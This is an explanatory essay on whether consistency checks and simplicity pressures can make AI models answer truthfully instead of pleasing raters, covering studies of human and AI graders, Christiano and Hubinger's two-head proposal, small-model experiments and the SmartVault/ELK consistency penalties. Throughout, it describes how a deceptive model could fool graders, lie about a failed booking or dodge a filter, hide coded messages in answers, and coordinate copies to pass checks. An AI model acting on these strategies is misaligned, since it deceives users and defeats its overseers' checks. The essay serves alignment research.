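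People usually didn't catch ChatGPT's mistakes. Its first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks that people did without prompting advice, and in nine of those 13 they ended up giving the same wrong answer.

In a larger experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people prepared AI answers to difficult yes-or-no questions. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People accepted a wrong answer less often when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. The contradictions occurred naturally in only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so other features of those three may have contributed. The result still supports both sides of the argument, because visible contradictions protected people from some falsehoods and consistent explanations made falsehoods more believable.

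*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides the most demanding test of whether people can check a model that knows more than they do. In the first study, 192 people each questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems in law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and suggested ways to cross-examine it, such as asking about each possible answer in a separate true-or-false question and resetting the conversation between questions. The model's own answer, given in advance, was wrong on exactly one of each person's four problems.

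The model had been wrong on 192 problems, and people got 72 of them right. In 40 of the 72, they had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together by asking in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it. So this kind of questioning helped people correct roughly a fifth of the model's errors, even though they had instructions, a financial reward and about seven minutes per problem. Overall, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

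In the second study, 106 people read answers from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many correct details, and each detail people confirmed seems to have made the conclusion more convincing.

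Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may stop working on better models, because a skilled deceiver, or a model with consistent but false beliefs, would rarely contradict itself. People may have succeeded with GPT-3.5 partly because it contradicted itself so often.

### AI graders as cross-checkers

However, people don't have to do the comparison. An AI grader can read thousands of answers without getting bored, and it can look at two of them side by side.

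The work needed to check for contradictions depends on how the developer groups the answers. A million answers form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them unrelated, so comparing every pair is impractical. Comparing each answer with one linked answer takes only 500,000 comparisons. If an AI grader already reads every answer once to score it, this roughly doubles the amount it reads. If the questions are arranged in linked groups of ten, the same amount of reading lets the grader check 45 pairs in every group, or 4.5 million in total. The developer has to know which questions are linked. This is easiest when someone writes them as a set, as in formal consistency checks.

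Using an AI grader largely answers the objection that nobody compares the answers, because it could raise the share of answers compared (see the earlier table) from near zero to 100%. It can't change how often a false answer contradicts the linked one, and it's uncertain how often it would detect the contradictions.

Contradictions can be hard to tell from harmless differences. Before their main experiment, Lee and colleagues compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers to repeated or rephrased questions and sorted the differences into five types. In the most common type, the two answers made the same points in different words. A grader that mistakes some of these for contradictions will penalise truthful answers. Recchia and colleagues point out that AI graders may also share people's confirmation bias. It would therefore be sensible to hide from the grader which answer the raters preferred.

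The model may also learn to get around the grader. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of their training data. In one setting, a chatbot had learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. With the filter, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of making one, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter read each conversation separately and wasn't looking for contradictions, but a model could get around a cross-checker in a similar way. If it loses marks for contradicting itself, it might start to say only that the bridge's capacity depends on conditions, because that wouldn't contradict its other answers. The developer would then have to penalise vagueness too.

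Finally, even a perfect grader would not determine how the model removes a contradiction. Suppose the bridge's limit is 65 tonnes, as before, and the model answers that the bridge can bear 80 tonnes but not 70. Raters score the false answer about 80 tonnes 0.1 higher than the truth, and the true answer about 70 tonnes 0.05 higher than its opposite. If the penalty for contradiction is large, the model scores best by giving up the smaller gain. It then answers yes to both weights, so the cross-check leads it to give two false answers instead of one.

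## Does consistency make the truth simpler to learn?

Training that favours compact accounts could push a model towards consistency even when nobody compares its answers. Whether this also favours the truth depends on which account is the most compact, and one way to measure compactness is to count bits.

### Counting bits

The description length of an account is the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to write it down. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the standard learning rule, minimum description length, which is to choose the predictor with the shortest description among all those that fit the data. Few predictors have short descriptions, since at most 2ᵏ can be described in *k* bits or fewer, so a short rule that fits a lot of data is unlikely to do so by luck.

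In the bridge example, recording ten separate yes-or-no answers takes ten bits, but picking one of the 11 consistent patterns takes log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. With a thousand weights, the separate answers take 1,000 bits and the consistent pattern takes about 10. This favours answers that follow a single limit over inconsistent ones, but it does not favour the true limit of 65 tonnes over a false one of 85.

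The false limit requires more storage when the model also has to fit other facts. Suppose the model already stores the thickness of the beams and the strength of the steel because it needs them for other predictions. It can then calculate the true limit of 65 tonnes instead of storing it. It can't calculate 85 tonnes from the same facts, so it has to store that figure separately, along with another cause for the cracked deck. However, if the model also stores what people believe about the bridge, it can get the 85 tonnes from those beliefs.

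Neural networks follow the minimum description length rule only roughly. They tend to be biased toward simple features, but *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) notes that this bias often makes them rely on shortcuts, which are patterns that work on the training data and fail elsewhere. Saying what people expect could be such a shortcut. Description length also measures only storage, not any extra computation that a false story might need.

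### Two heads on one world model

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the SmartVault thought experiment, proposed a way to specify the truthful policy in fewer bits. He called the truthful policy the "intended model". His "instrumental model" is the rater-pleasing policy, which predicts the answers that people would put in the training data.

The example is an AI that watches video of recent events and answers questions about the near future, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People who have seen what happened next supply the training answers.

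A truthful policy and one that predicts people's answers need the same world model, but the truthful policy also has to translate that model into words, which may take more bits than reusing the model's predictions of people. Christiano illustrates the difference with invented numbers. The world model takes N bits, say a trillion, and each policy adds a "head" that turns the model's contents into answers. A head that predicts people's answers takes 1,000 bits and a truthful one takes 10,000, so a learner biased toward short descriptions will choose the first. The 9,000-bit gap is tiny next to a trillion, but if each extra bit halves a policy's probability, the truthful policy starts out 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely.

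Christiano suggests that some of these bits are redundant. Imagine a language of ten words, each with two possible meanings. A dictionary takes ten bits, and so does a record of how one speaker uses the words. But anyone who has the dictionary and knows that the speaker uses words correctly can work out the record without storing it.

The proposed model has both heads, and training fills it in over two stages:

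1. Write down both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Fill in the rest of the world model, including the people, but accept only versions in which the two heads give the same answers to the training questions.

If the second stage accepted every version, it would take another N/2 bits. The total would be N + 11,000, which is worse than either policy alone. But picking one item from a list of 2ᵐ takes *m* bits, so a rule that strikes out most of the list makes the choice cheaper. Christiano assumes that a randomly filled-in person is about as unlikely to use language correctly as a randomly written truthful head. Since a correct truthful head takes 10,000 bits, only one version in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ passes, and the second stage costs 10,000 bits less:

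(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This equals the complexity of the rater-pleasing policy. The reduction comes from consistency between two ways of answering the same question, rather than between answers to linked questions.

The saving depends on a large and varied set of questions. Suppose a randomly filled-in person would answer each yes-or-no question correctly half the time, independently of the others. Agreement on 3,000 questions would then save 3,000 bits, and saving the full amount would take 10,000 questions. A question whose answer follows from earlier ones would add little to the saving.

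In practice, an ordinary preference for short descriptions wouldn't produce this compression. A model stored in compressed form would have to search for the missing half of its world model before it could answer anything, which would be far too slow. Christiano therefore moves the search into training.

Even if all this works, agreement can at best make the truthful model as simple to learn as the untruthful one, so something else has to favour the truthful model. A model could always make its heads agree by turning one into a copy of the other, so Christiano expects agreement to recover at most the bits needed to specify the truthful head.

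### Breaking the tie

Christiano's tie-breaker is a set of training questions that people get wrong. A simple labelling process asks one person what happened. A complex process uses camera footage, many people's accounts, computer records and help from other AI systems. A small dataset contains only questions that the simple process gets right. A large dataset adds questions that the simple process gets wrong, perhaps a tenth as many, with answers corrected by the complex process. The model's main head has to predict the answers in the large dataset, but the two heads have to agree only on the small one.

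A head can now answer truthfully (10,000 bits), predict the simple labels (1,000 bits), or predict the complex labels (2,000 bits). The table compares the main combinations.

| Main head | Other head | Bits for the heads | Saved by agreement | Total on top of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Predicts simple labels | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Truthful | Predicts complex labels | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
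| Predicts complex labels | Truthful | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Predicts complex labels | Predicts complex labels | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Predicts complex labels | Predicts simple labels | at least 2,000 | under 1,000 | over 1,000 |

A main head that predicts simple labels doesn't appear, because it would get the added questions wrong. Of the remaining combinations, the one that takes the fewest bits has a truthful main head. Christiano calls the assumptions behind this result somewhat heroic. One is that the complex process is harder to predict than the simple one. If both took 1,000 bits to predict, a model that merely predicted complex labels would again take as few bits as the truthful one.

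The labels also have to be almost free of mistakes that a model could predict. Suppose 1% of the labels on 100,000 yes-or-no questions are wrong. A truthful policy can fit them only with a list of exceptions, which takes about 8,100 bits, while a rater-pleasing policy, which predicts people's mistakes, needs no list. The list grows with the dataset, so even rare mistakes eventually outweigh any fixed advantage the truthful policy has in simplicity. Christiano suggests training only on pairs of answers where people are confident that one is better. Some mistakes do no harm. For example, if people miscount the chairs because one is out of sight, and the model doesn't know it's there either, the wrong count doesn't favour the rater-pleasing policy.

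### How a rater-pleasing model could use the same trick

Evan Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, looked for ways it could fail in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). The method is a contest in which a defender proposes a measure of simplicity that should favour the truthful model, and an attacker looks for an untruthful model that is even simpler by that measure.

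Hubinger first asks whether the truthful policy needs help. A world model that includes people already contains a lot of information about language, and a truthful head might be able to reuse that information. Hubinger finds this very plausible but gives two cases where it would fail. If the world model represents people as collections of neurons, a head can't easily work out what their words mean. If it represents people's reasoning, including their biases, a head that copies the reasoning will also copy the mistakes.

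One of the attacks uses consistency itself. In the two-stage scheme, the model specifies a condition that the second stage must satisfy, and this condition doesn't have to be agreement between the heads. A rater-pleasing model could instead require a world model without contradictions. Very few randomly filled-in world models would meet this condition, so it also saves bits. A truthful model can impose both conditions, but the savings may overlap. If ruling out contradictions saves 50,000 bits, and adding agreement raises the saving only to 57,000, then agreement offsets just 7,000 of the truthful head's 10,000 extra bits, and the rater-pleasing model is 3,000 bits simpler. To fix this, Hubinger suggests imposing the conditions in several rounds, so that the truthful head can also benefit from the ban on contradictions, but the analysis is unfinished.

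Hubinger considers one attack probably the most damaging to the original proposal. In it, the rater-pleasing model requires its world model to predict one part of each training input from the rest. This requirement could determine most of the world model, including its knowledge of language, so that also requiring agreement would save almost nothing. Hubinger proposes checking agreement on all possible inputs, so that the requirement no longer contains information about the training data.

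But people can't answer every question correctly, and where they can't, the two heads should disagree. The model therefore needs a test of whether a person should understand the question. Hubinger calls the resulting loophole "rocks for brains": the second stage can fill in a model of a person who understands nothing, so the test exempts every question and agreement saves no bits. He regards this as basically fatal unless someone finds a simple test that doesn't depend on the model of the person, such as one that picks out basic facts about the world.

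Two other problems have possible repairs:

- **Avoided events.** The second stage can fill in people who never let complicated things happen. If nobody ever chooses to live for a million years, the model doesn't have to work out what a million-year-old would say. Hubinger adapts a suggestion of Christiano's that makes this trick less profitable but doesn't always prevent it.
- **Uneven division.** The bit count assumes that a network can divide its world model between the stages at no cost. Hubinger suggests networks in which either part can grow, at a cost proportional to its size.

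A reader of Hubinger's post objected more broadly that a question such as how to design a chair has many honest answers, and that choosing the one that suits the asker takes a detailed model of people. A truthful head for open-ended questions might therefore have to do much of what the rater-pleasing head does. Christiano replied that the heads needn't match exactly, and that it might be enough for the truthful head's answers to look plausible to the predicted person.

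### Do small models prefer correct mathematics?

Christiano and Hubinger's work was theoretical. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested the simpler question of whether a model trained on text that contradicts itself prefers the correct version. The training used no raters, so any preference had to come from learning to predict the text.

In the main experiments, Krestnikov trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version the errors were random. In another, the incorrect solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. Description length suggests that a model should favour correct solutions over random errors, because it has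 to store random errors one by one. A false rule takes about as many bits as the true one, so the model should favour neither.

Measuring the preference takes some care. Suppose there are 12 possible wrong answers to a problem. A model that hasn't learned which error the text contains might put 50% of its probability on the correct answer and about 4% on each wrong one. The correct answer would beat any single wrong answer easily, even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce:

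share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong answer) over all of them)

A share of 50% means the model only reproduces how often each kind of answer appeared. Model size in the table is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Model size | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule | One false rule, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
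| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The largest of these models preferred the correct answer to random errors by nine percentage points. On a second set of problems, the figure was 59.4% for a model of the same size. Small models put a lot of probability on answers that never appeared in training, and the sum counts all of it against the correct answer, so their low figures don't show a preference for errors.

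None of the models preferred the truth to a consistent false rule. They preferred the true solution in slightly under 50% of pairs, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probability. When the false rule was more common, the models preferred it. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90%.

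### Predictable errors

Krestnikov's most informative test varied how easily a model could predict which wrong answer would appear. The false solutions added an offset to a product. In three conditions, the offset came from a fixed table of ten, and one digit of the problem, or the sum of two or three digits, determined which entry to use. In a harder condition, the choice depended on all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned the pattern. The figures below are for models with 474 million parameters. In every row except the single false rule, the correct answer competed with the same set of about 17 wrong answers.

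| What determined the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem (never learned) | 54.8% |
| Three digits | 48.8% |
| Two digits | 49.2% |
| One digit | 43.4% |
| A single false rule | 49.9% |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the model couldn't predict the error. The contrast was about as large in models with 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct answer's share was 56.6% when the error was chosen by chance and 43.7% when one digit determined it. But a share below 50% doesn't prove that a model favours the false answer, because it could just reflect lower confidence in the correct one. The correct answer still had a 65% share when compared with only the wrong answer that the one-digit pattern selected.

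The result matters for feedback training because raters' mistakes can be predictable too. If people overestimate the strength of every bridge that looks new, a model can easily learn that pattern and give the answers they prefer. No simple policy can reproduce mistakes that follow no pattern, so in that case the truth should have some advantage. Real raters probably make both kinds of mistake. The experiment doesn't measure how much each kind would affect a model trained on ratings, and its models are far smaller than current ones.

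### Two failed tests and an exception

If compression explains the preference for correct answers, the preference should grow as the false account takes more bits to describe. Krestnikov tested this prediction in two ways, and it failed both times.

One test gave each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. With ten rules, a model needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3, extra bits per problem to record which rule was used. The smallest model's preference for correct answers should therefore have risen with the number of rules, but it was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. Part of the drop between two and ten rules comes from the way the measure adds up more wrong answers.

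The other test used a single false rule that added an offset from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. A longer table takes more bits to store, but at 86 million parameters it didn't raise the correct answer's share, which was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the one wrong answer in the text, its share appeared to rise with table length, from 55.6% to 71.8%. This happened because the models hadn't fully learned the longer tables and spread their probability over many wrong answers.

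An earlier version of the paper treated such pairwise results as evidence for compression. Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim and now offers compression only as an interpretation. The experiments support the narrower claim that models favour the truth over unpredictable errors but, in most conditions, not over consistent ones.

The exception is the table with one number. This false rule is simple and consistent, since it always adds the same amount to the product, but the model still gave the correct answer 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but notes that the rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct. Perhaps the model favours the correct answer because the false step conflicts with the correct arithmetic around it, as the argument about linked questions would predict.

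Krestnikov found further support for this by tying problems solved by a false rule to checks from other areas of mathematics. The smallest model then preferred the correct solution in 71% of pairs, up from 47%, and the 86-million-parameter model in 61%, up from 51%. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to asking linked questions. But it used only the pairwise measure, which had exaggerated the preference elsewhere, so it needs repeating with the full sum.

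### Why language models represent truth at all

A truthful head would take far fewer bits to specify than Christiano's 10,000 if the model already marked statements as true or false internally, because the head could simply use those marks. Several studies have found something similar in many models, where a simple classifier can separate true from false statements by their position along one direction in the model's internal activity. Ordinary training text doesn't label statements as true or false, so why a model would learn such a direction needs explaining.

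*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that predicting who is writing helps a model. Reliable sources share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, so a model can group them into a truthful "persona". The researchers trained the Alpaca model on true answers to questions that often attract misconceptions. Its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74% as scored by an AI judge, and from 32% to 58% as scored by people. Training on ordinary trivia brought no such improvement. However, "no" is often the right answer to the misconception questions, which may account for part of the gain.

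Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on arithmetic attributed to invented authors. Each author used either the true or the false meaning of each symbol. When some authors were reliable across all symbols, the model predicted correct answers from a reliable author even for a symbol that author had not used in training. When each author was right about different symbols, the model did not do this. The true and false meanings were equally easy to compute, so the study leaves open whether truthful answers are simpler to model in real text.

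*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how false statements can help predict each other without any clues from style. In a collection of news articles, human annotators had labelled about 2.1% of event mentions as definitely false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. One falsehood in an article therefore makes others more likely, and a model can use this to improve its predictions. In the paper's simplified setting, knowing whether the source is truthful saves up to one bit per prediction if half the sources are untruthful, and about 0.08 bits if 1% are.

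A small network trained on such data memorised the facts within about 1,000 steps, but separated true from false only after about 7,500. The truth of earlier statements also affected Llama 3 8B, a full-sized language model, which gave the correct next answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false statements than after true ones.

Compression helps produce an internal mark of truth here, but "true" in the small network means only what the training text usually gives as the answer. If most texts repeat a misconception, the same process would mark it as true. A head that read the mark would then repeat the misconception, much as a head that pleases raters would.

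Whether a model follows what is true or what sounds true can also change during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training went on, the models repeatedly switched between the two, with no steady progress towards truth. The researchers think that general and shallow ways of answering compete for limited space in the network, and that recent training data may determine which one the model uses. Larger models switched less, but still switched on harder tasks.

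A single direction also does not work equally well everywhere. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that how well it works depends on the layer of the network, the type and difficulty of the task, and the instructions in the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that in two models, before any fine-tuning, the direction tracked whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the word "not". A head that read this direction would have classified "Paris is not in France" as true. After fine-tuning on example answers, the direction sorted such statements correctly in both models.

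## Is a consistent false story harder to compute than the truth?

A false story may take few bits to store but a lot of computation to keep consistent. Christiano and colleagues explore this possibility in their report on the SmartVault. They assume that the AI and the people watching the video each reason with a Bayes net, a network in which each node stands for a fact about the world and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. The AI's predictor has already worked out the likely state of the nodes in its own net to forecast the video, so the direct translator only has to look up the relevant ones. The human simulator has to start from the forecast video and reason through a viewer's net to find out what the viewer would conclude.

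Developers could therefore try to favour the direct translator by penalising computing time. This fails if the predictor's net is much larger than the person's. Simulating a person takes about the same amount of computation however large the predictor becomes, but translation can take more, because a fact such as "the diamond is in the room" may depend on more and more nodes. Linked questions could make the penalty favour the direct translator again by requiring extra computation from the human simulator that the direct translator avoids.

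### How the penalty works

The human simulator can treat each video on its own because ordinary training scores each answer on its own. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a penalty that depends on many answers at once:

1. Choose some facts that a person can describe in words, such as whether anyone tampered with the camera and whether the diamond is safe.
2. Run the predictor on many situations and have the question-answerer state the facts in each.
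3. Count the answers to estimate how often each combination of facts occurs.
4. Rate how implausible a person would find those frequencies if the answers were honest, and add that rating to the loss.

A person who compares many answers can notice patterns that no single answer reveals. Some patterns could mean that the world works in a way people don't yet understand. Others make more sense if the model's answers are based on a different picture of the world from the one it uses to make predictions.

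Random comparisons could make cheating require a lot of computation. A dishonest question-answerer can't predict which other situations the check will include, so it may have to process a huge number of them before it answers. If situations differ in 40 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.1 trillion possibilities. The direct translator doesn't need to process the other situations, because its answers all describe a single world model. Christiano and colleagues suggest that answering honestly might then be the easiest way to score well.

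They would also accept a weaker result, in which the dishonest strategy that is easiest to compute has to use direct translation as one of its steps. The trained model would then contain a direct translator, which developers could try to extract. The researchers put the chance of improving their penalties enough to get this weaker result at below 50%.

### A suspicious correlation

In their worked example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the AI prevents it. In some situations, the AI has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera to hide the theft, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time.

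The example also includes an innocuous-looking action, X, in which the AI repeatedly reads one location in a computer's memory. This can corrupt neighbouring locations, and in this example it is the first step towards tampering with the camera. The AI understands this, so it gives tampering a 49% chance when X occurs. A person who notices X doesn't see why it matters and still gives tampering a 1% chance. Given X, the AI expects the diamond to look safe about 50% of the time, while the person still expects 2%.

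In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs that include X, the diamond looks safe in about 500. For each of these, the human simulator computes what a viewer would think. The viewer considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely. Either is enough to explain the video, so the viewer has little reason to think both happened. Across all 1,000 runs, the human simulator's answers imply about 250 cases of tampering, about 250 protected diamonds, and only two or three cases of both.

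| Probabilities given X | Tampering | Diamond protected | Both | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, before seeing the video | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6.2% |

Christiano and colleagues give the human simulator's probability for "both" tampering and protection as 0.5%, apparently by mistake; it should be 0.25%. Their method multiplies the probability a person would assign after seeing a safe-looking diamond by the AI's probability that the diamond looks safe. The person would give "both" a probability of 0.01% / 1.99%, or about 0.5%, and multiplying that by the AI's 50% gives 0.25%. The corrected figure makes the pattern more suspicious, because it makes "both" 25 times rarer than it would be if tampering and protection were unrelated, compared with about 12 times for the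 printed figure.

The factor of 25 comes from the size of the person's error. Let *r* be the AI's probability that the diamond looks safe divided by the person's, here 50% / 2% = 25. The human simulator multiplies the person's probabilities of tampering, protection and both together by *r*. For the two events to stay uncorrelated, the probability of both would have to be multiplied by *r*², so it is too low by a factor of *r*. If the person's probability is right, *r* is 1 and the correlation disappears. If the person overestimates how often the diamond looks safe, *r* is below 1 and the correlation becomes positive. The check therefore has to compare the AI's probability with the person's to determine which kind of correlation to penalise.

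Real events can be negatively correlated too. For example, the AI may have the resources to tamper with the camera or stop the robber, but not both. Christiano and colleagues maintain that the human simulator's correlation will still be more negative whenever people underestimate how often the diamond looks safe. A reader gave a counterexample in 2022. Suppose that, given X, the AI tampers 25% of the time, protects the diamond 25% of the time and never does both. The diamond still looks safe half the time, so the human simulator answers as before, with a correlation of about −0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. The direct translator's correlation is −0.33, so the honest answers look slightly more suspicious.

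The reply conceded that such cases exist but argued that they should be rare. Correlations between events should be lower than people expect about as often as they are higher, and most of the differences should be small. On that view, a penalty averaged over many actions could still favour the direct translator, even though it would sometimes penalise truthful answers.

### Two provers who cannot talk

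Christiano and colleagues compare their random checks to a result about interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover, who wants the checker to accept a claim. One prover can convince the checker only of claims in a class called PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with unlimited time but memory that grows at most polynomially with the question's length. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1990 that two provers who can't communicate extend this to NEXP, a class in which the proof of a "yes" answer can be exponentially long, too long for the checker to read.

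A map-colouring game shows how the second prover helps. The provers claim that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The checker picks a border at random and asks one prover for the colour of the country on one side and the other prover for the colour of the country on the other. Sometimes the checker asks both about the same country, to make sure they are using the same colouring.

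A single prover who heard both questions could always name two different colours. Separated provers have to rely on a colouring they agreed beforehand, and if no valid colouring exists, theirs will fail on at least one border. When four countries all touch each other, there are six borders, and any three-colouring fails on at least one of them. Asking about a random border then catches the provers at least one time in six, and asking 20 times catches them at least 97% of the time. On an enormous map with only one bad border, a random question would almost never land on it. Babai, Fortnow and Lund's method solves this by making the provers encode their answers so that any error shows up in many places.

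One network answering in separate conversations resembles the two provers if each copy sees only its own question. The copies share the same weights, but the theorem already allows for provers who agree on any strategy in advance, as long as neither finds out what the other has been asked.

However, the theorem deals with mathematical claims that the checker can state exactly. The checker has the map, and if the claim is false, the map has no valid colouring. In the SmartVault, people see only the video, so a dishonest model can describe a different world that fits the video. This is like letting the provers describe a different map that can be coloured with three colours. The copies can also coordinate easily, since each can predict what the same person would believe.

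The theorem shows that provers cannot reliably get a false claim accepted, however much computing power they have. It does not show that honesty takes little computation, because honest provers may still need an exponential amount of work to find the proof of a true claim. To conclude that a truthful policy takes the least computation, we would need to separately compare how much computation it takes to translate the world model with how much the best available lie takes.

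The copies may also find a way to communicate. Another reader suggested in 2022 that a very capable model could leave hints for other copies in its surroundings. One of the report's authors agreed that the report hadn't really addressed this, but thought developers might be able to prevent it by running each training example under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, if this required little enough extra computation.

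### The "look consistent" game

Christiano and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. Once training penalises inconsistency, a dishonest question-answerer has to look consistent on whatever checks people can apply, rather than imitate a person's answer to each video. The penalty fails if the question-answerer can do this dishonestly with less computation than direct translation takes.

They suspect that a way to cheat always exists, because people usually need something besides consistency to choose between rival stories, such as a preference for simple theories that have worked before. They also think cheating could be quick in some possible worlds, because its success depends mostly on what people believe and much less on the details of the predictor. They describe this argument as far from conclusive, and think some check might still give honesty a large advantage.

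One proposed strategy for cheating the correlation check has the question-answerer start with the human simulator's probabilities. It then looks for an action like X that would make two other facts seem suspiciously related, and shifts its probabilities for those facts the other way without changing what they imply about the video. It repeats this until the reduction in the consistency penalty outweighs the penalty for departing from the answers people expect.

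In the vault example, it could report tampering in 293 of the 1,000 runs, a protected diamond in 293, and both in 86. Tampering and protection would then look unrelated, which removes the suspicious pattern, and the diamond would still look safe in 500 runs, matching the video. But the AI really protects the diamond in only 10 runs, so the cheat would report protection about 29 times as often as it happens.

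A dishonest question-answerer could even look more consistent than an honest one. People have mistaken beliefs about which events go together, so some honest answers will seem implausible to them. The dishonest one can avoid combinations that people find implausible, or create a correlation in the direction that the check rewards. Christiano and colleagues would like a penalty that is always lowest for the direct translator, but they expect this to be difficult and have very little idea whether the problem is fatal. If the problem can't be solved, a larger penalty will only strengthen the incentive to cheat.

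### Can a small model hide the inconsistencies?

One step of the cheating strategy could take a lot of computation. To shift its probabilities in the right direction, the question-answerer has to determine whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe when X occurs. The obvious method is to run the full predictor on several situations that include X, which could take more computation than translating honestly.

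Christiano and colleagues suggest a way that takes less compute. If the person's net has size *N* and the predictor's has size 10¹² × *N*, a dishonest question-answerer could use an intermediate model of size 2*N*. Such a model would contain more information than the person's net, so where its answers differ from the person's, the person is probably wrong. If compute is proportional to size, running the intermediate model a million times would still take only one 500,000th as much compute as running the predictor once.

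In 2022, a reader doubted that such a small intermediate model would be enough to get the question-answerer past the check. The intermediate model might detect the memory trick, but there could be a stranger hack that only the full predictor can detect. If people ran the check on situations that included this hack, the intermediate model wouldn't detect their error, and the question-answerer would fail to hide the suspicious correlation. The direct translator would pass, so the reader thought developers could set the penalties to favour it.

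A defender of the report's argument replied that the cheat would be only slightly less consistent and would make up for it by being faster and simpler. The reader asked why it would be only slightly less consistent, when a model of size 2*N* should fix only a small fraction of the disagreements between a person and a model a trillion times larger. The defender answered that the largest model isn't that much better at prediction. In the defender's view, the most suspicious correlations come from people's biggest errors, which the intermediate model is also likely to notice. The defender added that even a vague guess at the size of an error removes most of the correlation.

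This reply is less convincing for the cases the SmartVault is meant to illustrate. The AI searches for plans whose video looks good, so it may tend to choose hacks that people and slightly larger models both fail to understand. But the cheat mainly has to predict which way people will err. "People underestimate how often this AI produces a safe-looking video" might be a good guess for most unfamiliar actions, and it takes hardly any computation.

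The two also discussed ranking the penalties so that speed would count only when two question-answerers were equally consistent. The defender pointed out that this wouldn't help if people's own mistakes made the cheat look more consistent than the truth. The reader then asked whether the counterexample would still hold if someone found a check on which the direct translator always did best. The defender suspected it would but wasn't sure, and was keen to see any such check that worked. Neither offered a calculation or experiment that could settle how large the intermediate model has to be.

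### Facts that consistency leaves free

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to propose solutions to the whole problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* describes the main types among the 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. To win, a proposal only had to survive the counterexamples published so far, and the center found new counterexamples to the winning proposals. Several of these show how a model can pass consistency checks without being honest.

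One family of proposals rewarded the question-answerer for being useful to a second AI, for instance by helping it guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should be informative, but a dishonest question-answerer could use its answers as a code, choosing yes or no to encode a message wherever people don't know the truth. Several entrants added consistency constraints to stop it from making up each answer independently.

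The constraints don't cover facts that are unconnected to anything else, such as the center's example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no facts allow about a billion consistent stories, which leaves plenty of room for a code. Developers could avoid questions that are obviously irrelevant to the task, but tampering creates the same freedom in relevant ones. If someone may have replaced the camera's picture, the video no longer determines what is in the room or whether anyone tampered with the camera.

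Another proposal is to compare nearly identical situations. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing a film of the untouched vault, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the camera's video. The direct translator gives almost the same account of the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe, so a penalty on abrupt changes should catch it.

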